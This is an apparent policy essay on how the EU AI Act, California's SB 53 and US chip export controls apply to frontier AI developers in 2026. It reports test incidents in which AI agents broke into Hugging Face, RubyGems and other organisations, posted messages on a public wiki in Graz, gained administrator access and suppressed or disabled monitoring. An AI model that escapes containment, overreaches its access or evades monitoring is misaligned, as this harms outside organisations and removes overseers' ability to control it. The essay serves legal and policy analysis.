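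Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through information requests, tests, orders and fines of up to 3% of a large company's worldwide turnover. The staff is small for the task. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, put the whole AI Office at 140 people, 40 of them working on AI safety. The Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but that the Office needs more political backing, money and technical expertise to use them.

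### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, and the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models turns them into more specific commitments. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. By the time the duties began in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

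A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies. The Commission may then ask it more questions. The choice still matters because signatories have accepted a particular account of what the law requires inside their companies.

Commitment 8 is a good example. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a signatory must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is sound. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A developer that took this seriously would have to decide who could question a dangerous experiment before running it. But the commitment leaves room for interpretation, and the Commission published this guidance only in October 2026, more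 than a year after the first companies signed.

OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk became unacceptable (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Those promises became relevant within a year.

### The incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that during security testing its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and data. The same month, Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic's tests were supposed to keep the models away from real systems, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

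More cases came to light in September. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been using a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On 11 September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language, in May. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

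The harm came from work that a developer would normally consider an internal matter, and none of these companies had released the models to attack anyone. The incidents are therefore an unusually direct test of how far the Act extends into a laboratory.

### The Commission's first steps

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the break-ins. Both give the AI Office documents voluntarily, though the exact dates are unclear |
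| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 1 September | The Commission confirms that more than 30 companies have received requests |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report about the Graz wiki |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman mentions the power to recall models |
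| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| October | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings may open in December or January |

Press accounts disagree about who received the August requests and when. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, dates them to 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported two days later that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

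The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gave a more precise account in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Separately, it had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, all of which had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. So the figure of 30 is not the number of companies under suspicion because of the break-ins.

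Virkkunen also said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider, because it was already in close dialogue with some. OpenAI and Anthropic were in close contact with the Commission at the time, so they may not have received any in August. But according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she told the Scientific Panel in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission has not published a list of recipients.

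The requests about the break-ins came later. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as the recipients. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Panel members had contributed questions since their meeting on 9 October, so the Office presumably sent the final version after that date.

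On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as already investigating both companies. If Euronews meant the same requests, the Office sent them within five days of the panel's meeting. Virkkunen's speech in Dublin that day doesn't confirm this, because the requests she mentioned were about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, the same subjects she had listed for Euractiv in August.

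The AI Office moved from talks to requests for information because it found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Euronews. By early December it had not gone much further, and the Commission had announced no finding that either company had broken the Act. When Bloomberg reported that proceedings were likely, a Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

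Formal proceedings in December would begin about five months after the two companies disclosed the break-ins. Models' time horizons would grow about 2.6-fold in that time, based on METR's latest estimate of the trend. A five-month response would be slow compared with the technology but quick for a regulator that gained its powers only in August.

### What the exemptions cover

Two provisions limit the Act's reach into research. Article 2(6) exempts AI models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release.

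Article 2(6) is unlikely to exempt many of a frontier developer's models. OpenAI and Anthropic train models to sell access to them, so research is rarely the sole purpose. A prototype built only to study a scientific question might qualify, but most models under test are candidates for release or steps towards a product.

Article 2(8) is a much better defence because it also covers commercial development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests.

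The Act's wording mostly supports him. Even its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research or prototyping before releasing them. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 depend on that definition, so a company seems to have no duties under either article for a model that falls outside it.

However, the exemption in Article 2(8) covers only work on a model before its release, so a company cannot use it for a security test of a model already on sale in the EU. Euronews described the incidents as happening before release, but the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU. Article 2(8) also expressly requires research and testing to comply with other EU law, including data-protection rules.

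### Whether the Act covers a model from the start of training

The Commission told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. Part of the Act supports this. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen long before release. These rules suggest that the Commission's oversight covers at least some of what happens before release.

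A hypothetical case shows how the two sets of provisions might fit together. Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, the model breaks into a Lyon hospital's computers during a test in March, and the developer releases it in June. After the release, the developer is plainly a provider, and the Commission could ask whether it had assessed the risk of an escape before the March test. On this interpretation, Article 2(8) protects the experiment itself but does not excuse a provider for managing risk badly before release.

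If the developer instead abandons the model in April without releasing it, it is difficult to say who the provider is or which duties applied in March. The hospital has suffered the same harm, but the Commission's case is much weaker. A developer could therefore reduce its legal exposure by keeping a dangerous model in-house, contrary to what legislators wanted.

Companies that keep a model in-house may also use it heavily, for instance to write the code for their next product. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, the duties should not apply to "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product" or service to others, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. Supporters of a broad interpretation can argue that the duties should therefore apply when the internal use *is* essential to a product. But exempting one case doesn't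 establish that the duties apply in every other case, and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack.

Geography also limits the Act, which treats a company's own use of an AI system as putting it into service only if that use takes place in the EU. An American developer that runs an unreleased model in California isn't obviously doing anything on the European market. The lifecycle argument is therefore weaker for the purely internal models that worry many safety researchers than for models that a company eventually sells in Europe.

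### Whether an escape ends the exemption

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower theory, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face as an example, and Euronews noted that the incident had affected EU customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

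This claim is more modest than the one the Commission made to Soares a few weeks earlier. If the duties applied from the first day of training, the Commission would not need an escape before it could enforce them. Perhaps it believes the duties exist throughout development but prefers to enforce them only when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible use of a small staff, but it would leave developers unsure whether they were legally bound before then.

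The best textual support for applying the Act to the break-ins is the last sentence of Article 2(8): "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." A model that enters another organisation's computers has reached the real world. But the Act defines testing in real world conditions as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, to gather data outside a laboratory. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic set out to run a trial on the organisations their models entered, so a court would have to stretch the definition to cover an accident.

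An escape is also hard to describe as a release. Under the Act, a company puts a model on the market by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. Nobody supplied a model to Hugging Face in this way. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent had been put into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation and said its concepts raise complex questions when a model has not been released.

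The Commission's stronger arguments are about the Act's purpose. EU courts interpret a law in light of its purpose and tend to prefer an interpretation that gives it practical effect. The Act lists loss of control among the risks that providers must manage, and a model can get out of control before release as easily as afterwards. Exempting every pre-release escape would exclude much of this risk from that duty. But courts are usually reluctant to uphold a heavy fine when a company could not have known from the text that its conduct was illegal.

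The Act's text supports the lifecycle argument better than the argument from escape, at least for models that later go on sale. The two arguments can also be combined. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The escape would then be evidence of an earlier breach, and the Commission would not have to prove that the escape was a release. No court has ruled on these arguments.

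How the Act constrains development also depends on which theory is right. If the Commission can examine risk management from the start of training, the Act can limit development directly. If the Commission has to wait for an escape, enforcement is reactive, but a developer that fears the consequences still has a reason to contain its models better. If Scannell is right, a developer can ignore the Act's safety duties during testing until release approaches.

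### Remedies for a model that is not on sale

Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its toughest powers are poorly suited to laboratory incidents. It cannot recall a model that nobody outside the company uses. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That power would be more useful here, if the exemption allows the Commission to use it.

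Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin described a related problem to Soares. A provider can say it has fixed the fault, or has shut down the model and moved to another, which leaves regulators nothing to restrict. He would prefer regulators to specify what they could require in future, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the developer has solved the safety problem.

The Commission's power to order a company to reduce a serious risk may allow it to limit work inside a laboratory. Before issuing an order, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding. OpenAI or Anthropic could then have a legal duty to isolate its test environments in a particular way. Because the company would have helped write the terms, this would support the mutual-shaping view at least as well as the steering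 view.

### Compliance before anyone could enforce the Act

If the steering view is right, the law should have influenced developers in the year before enforcement, because they knew what was coming. Mätzler says supervision was very cooperative until August 2026, and that when the AI Office asks questions now, it assumes providers used that time to prepare their documents and decide how to comply.

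The evidence on compliance with the duty to publish training summaries is discouraging. Publishing a summary takes little effort compared with training a model, yet Euractiv reports that many developers had published only sketchy information or none. A year after the duty began, the Commission still had to write to more than 30 companies about copyright. Some may have an excuse, since the Act gives developers another two years to comply for models released before August 2025. A detailed summary can also help copyright owners sue, which could cost a developer much more than writing it. Still, the pattern roughly fits the reactive view, which predicts that companies will put off an unwelcome duty until an authority asks about it.

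The record on incident reporting is more mixed. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident in May, although the Commission considers that the Act required it to. By late August, Euractiv had reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had also filed a report about the Graz wiki.

This could be a company learning to comply as enforcement approached, but publicity explains it equally well. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the Hugging Face and Graz incidents by the time news of its reports appeared, whereas the RubyGems incident stayed out of public view until researchers described it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade article, cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the Graz incident for weeks before they confirmed it. The Commission's spokesman would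 not say when the incident report arrived. That date would help distinguish the two explanations, because a report filed before the story broke would be much better evidence for the law's influence than one filed afterwards.

Experts on the Scientific Panel worry that many other incidents go unreported, according to Euronews. If they are right, the known cases are a biased sample, mostly incidents that somebody outside the company could discover.

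The clearest action developers took before enforcement was to sign the Code, which existed because of the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter committed to written safety frameworks and named responsibilities. But some had published safety policies before the Code was written, so it is hard to know how much their practice changed. There is still no well-documented case of a developer training a different model or cancelling a risky test before August 2026 because of the Act's duties. The Code's commitments did not prevent the summer's break-ins, although nobody knows how many others they prevented.

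The first months of enforcement do not fit the reactive view perfectly either. Legislators had set the date of 2 August 2026 two years earlier, so the Commission's powers did not come from the break-ins, and the copyright questions were unrelated to the break-ins. The October requests were plainly a reaction to them. The Commission used an older law to respond, and the break-ins determined what it asked about first.

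The companies' replies could be valuable evidence if they became public, but they would need careful reading because the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed as a result of the incidents, not the Act. Both companies had other reasons to improve containment, including embarrassment and the risk of another break-in. The US Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents from both on 14 October, according to Axios, and California was considering its own response.

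## Do duties to publish and report change what developers do? California's SB 53

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 has no general exemption for research and testing, and some of its duties explicitly cover models used only internally. But it sets no safety standard of its own. The largest developers must write and publish a document on how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and report certain incidents. How much the law changes their behavior depends on what they were already doing and whether anyone checks their compliance.

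### What the statute requires

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations applies from the start of training, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online collection of AI laws. A company can therefore fall under the law before it finishes its first model of that size. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

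| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review it yearly, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before release or at the same time |
| Send the state a summary of assessed risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
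| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | Large developers | At all times, with monthly updates to the person who complained |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles a model that gets around oversight during internal use. The developer must describe its approach to each, but the statute does not prescribe one. A developer with a lenient test for danger could probably comply by publishing that test and following it.

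Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Large developers can be penalized for a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow their own frameworks.

The statute also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a model switch off its monitoring would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments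 narrowed who qualifies.

### What California dropped from SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

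The penalties were larger too. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, a first fine could have been $50 million, fifty times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as first steps, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Wiener rewrote SB 53, which the newsletter calls a "weaker sequel", around those recommendations. The new bill kept the vetoed bill's written safety plan but dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement and the audits.

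Companies also lobbied over SB 53, and Winshell says in an earlier article, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), that legislators weakened it as a result. In a letter that August, OpenAI (2025) encouraged the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final statute has a narrower provision, which allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted, though the letter may not be the reason.

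### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Department of Justice later filed against OpenAI. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Pho reported that the state nevertheless concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

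The statute's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It covers only frontier models, so if the experimental models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have had nothing to report, no matter what the models did. For models above that threshold, the definition has four clauses.

The clause on stolen or altered weights covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The agents attacked another company's servers, and no injuries have been publicly reported. Even the theft of OpenAI's best model would fall outside this clause if nobody were injured. The statute's whistleblower chapter has a version of the clause that also counts property damage, so the drafters had a broader test available.

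**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The break-in was of a listed kind, but the harm was too small. A lawyer could argue that a smaller harm counts if the same escape might have ended in catastrophe, because the definition refers to a risk. The more natural reading is that the catastrophe has to happen.

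**Loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but this clause again requires death or bodily injury.

The clause on deceiving the developer requires no injury, but the model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke that behaviour do not count. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, which may have deceived Hugging Face but did not obviously deceive OpenAI. Escaping a test environment defeats a control, but exploiting a software flaw is not clearly deception. The state's conclusion is defensible under this clause, though much less clearly than under the others.

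A later disclosure seems to fit the deception clause better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The public would not know if OpenAI also filed an incident report with the state, because those reports are confidential.

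Three of the four clauses therefore apply only after somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred, so the reporting duty is largely reactive. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophic harm. The break-in would probably have qualified. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original bill.

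### The missing risk tiers

The duty to follow a published framework applies even when no one is injured, and a small non-profit has tried to hold OpenAI to that duty. The Midas Project, a self-described AI industry watchdog, made its first allegation in February 2026, about a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it had used for several years. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

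OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work alone for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the three groups that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

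In May, OpenAI published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the law's requirement. In it, OpenAI committed to assess each new model for the dangers of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, OpenAI would assign a tier from one to three, which would determine the safeguards.

In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had never published a tier. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found none in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had evaluated these models under the older Preparedness Framework and given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that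 the summer's break-ins had made most pressing.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices line up with regulatory requirements. If Forlini describes the May document correctly, this answer is weak, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, not just explain it. OpenAI could say it assigned the tiers privately, but the statute also requires it to publish a summary of the results of assessments made under the framework. Its best defence is probably that the older evaluations assessed substantially the same risks, though this is hardest to argue for loss of control.

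The potential penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The maximum would be $3 million if a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier, for four dangers in each release.

### What the attorney general did

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had not announced a separate case over the missing tiers by early December 2026. His office had told Fortune in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

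Attorney General Bonta did act on the break-in. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it broke its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

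The complaint's caption names California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law, but not SB 53. The choice makes sense because Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, whereas a developer that breaks its framework faces only a capped penalty under SB 53. SB 53 expressly leaves such older remedies in place. A breach of SB 53 could still matter in the case, since the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that other statutes make unlawful.

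SB 53 may also help this kind of lawsuit because it makes developers publish detailed safety commitments every year, which gives prosecutors more promises to compare with what happened. Bonta, for example, argues partly that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and close monitoring.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so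 that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

That definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack without requiring an injury or a billion-dollar loss. It might not have covered agents leaving messages on a public wiki in Graz, because such messages need not expose anything confidential. It also would not have covered an attack that Bonta's complaint describes on OpenAI's own infrastructure, in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems, because no other organisation was involved. The request for stronger internal controls addresses that problem, but it would not require developers to tell the state when those controls fail.

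OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended, and the changes it asked for had not become law by early December. The governor's separate proposal for emergency shutdown powers goes much further than anything OpenAI requested. The timing suggests that the break-in changed OpenAI's position, since a year earlier the company had been looking for ways to satisfy California by following rules set elsewhere. A company under investigation also has a motive to support reform.

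### New York and Illinois

AEI notes that the New York and Illinois laws have the same main elements as California's. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature approved in June 2025, before California passed SB 53, forbade releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. New York still has a shorter reporting deadline than California, and its maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. By adopting similar laws, the two states have made SB 53's approach the American norm, at least until Congress decides whether to override it.

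### New documents and old practices

According to the statute's findings, the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. The duty to have a framework therefore probably changed little at first for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that had published almost nothing before 2026 would be a better test of the law's effect.

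Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework alongside the new framework it published in May. A company with two documents can write one for regulators and use the other to make decisions. OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project comes close to describing this arrangement, which resembles the pattern Edelman found in employers' responses to discrimination law.

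OpenAI's new framework did differ in content from the old one, most importantly by adding loss of control. But SB 53 may not have caused the change. The framework lists the same four dangers that the EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess, and the code also calls for risk tiers. One of the four, harmful manipulation, is not in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI had signed the code in 2025, so it would have had reason to write much of the framework without SB 53. And if the Midas Project is right, the new content was missing from the safety reports for three successive releases.

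The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is more direct evidence about developers' conduct. Critics read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards, but OpenAI released the model under a more permissive reading. SB 53 gave the critics a legal argument and gave OpenAI a reason to explain itself publicly, but there is no sign that the law delayed the release or changed the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI later began rewriting its safety rules because of the break-in.

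SB 53's clearest addition is that developers must regularly send a state office a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, including models the public may never see. Having to prepare these summaries could change how a developer uses its models internally. But the summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with what companies did before.

### Trusting developers and checking them

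Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53's focus on gathering evidence as an alternative both to setting detailed rules now, which may lock in bad ones, and to waiting, which may allow serious harm. The argument has some force because tests in this field can become obsolete within a year.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation in February "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A developer writes its own framework and may change it at any time, as long as it follows the framework and tells the truth about it. The 30-day rule does little to stop a developer from changing its framework to suit a release. It could weaken the framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change with its reasons almost a month later.

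A developer can rewrite its framework, but it must justify each material change in public, where employees, customers and rivals can read it. Amending the framework also does not cure an earlier breach. A rule that fixed every safeguard in advance would prevent developers from replacing bad tests with better ones. The criticism of letting developers rewrite their frameworks is strongest when competition pushes them all to weaken their promises at the same time, because none then looks worse than the others.

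The law's larger weakness is verification. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require an audit or give officials the right to test a model, which the European Commission has. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". That may help the state ask better questions, but not necessarily get answers. Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

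Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs stronger evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. They disclose that several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen, now at the Office of Emergency Services.

From 1 January 2027, that office must publish anonymised figures each year on the incidents it has reviewed. If the figures include incidents that no outsider had discovered, developers are reporting things they could have kept quiet. A count of zero would be much harder to interpret, because the reporting threshold is so high that even the Hugging Face attack fell below it.

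## Do controls on chip exports limit what can be built?

US export controls are the strongest candidate for a structural constraint because they apply to the chips a developer needs before it can train anything. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, cannot ship its best ones to China without a licence, even for a harmless use. The controls also cover chips that foreign manufacturers make with American technology, including TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

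### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, rates chips mainly by "total processing performance". This is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. In October 2022 BIS set the threshold at 4,800, just below the score of Nvidia's A100, then a common chip for training large models.

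The 2022 rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections. Colombian procurement showed the same clustering just below a legal line, but the cause is much clearer here because Nvidia made these versions for the Chinese market. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

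The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later by dropping the test of connection speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less processing power but fast memory, so it is better at running models than at training them.

### Four years of changes

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to send advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
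| October 2023 | BIS extends the controls to the A800 and H800 and to more countries |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20 |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
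| July 2025 | The administration agrees to license the H20 |
| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider licences for the H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips and requires licences for five more countries |

The AI Diffusion Rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licences to export not only chips but also the weights of certain advanced models that developers keep private. BIS never enforced the rule and formally repealed most of it in November 2026, so the controls now apply almost entirely to hardware.

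Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to send the H200 to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning officials would refuse them by default. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score too high to qualify.

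The conditions suggest that officials had learned from the H800. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new one to stay within the limit. A seller may ship to China no more than half of what it ships to American customers, and must show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The chips therefore travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

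For American developers, these conditions are closer to help than to constraint, since they give American buyers first claim on the supply.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent the same chip in another country. BIS tries to stop this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

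The limit is a combined score of 12 million at one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach that score. Working on 16-bit numbers at 40% of their top speed, they would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's compute threshold, and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26. The limit would therefore obstruct frontier training at any single site. A company might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres, but training one model across them would be difficult.

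Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what to show users of online shops and social media. The same chips can run software that recommends videos or train a language model, so a data centre's operator has to know what its customers use them for.

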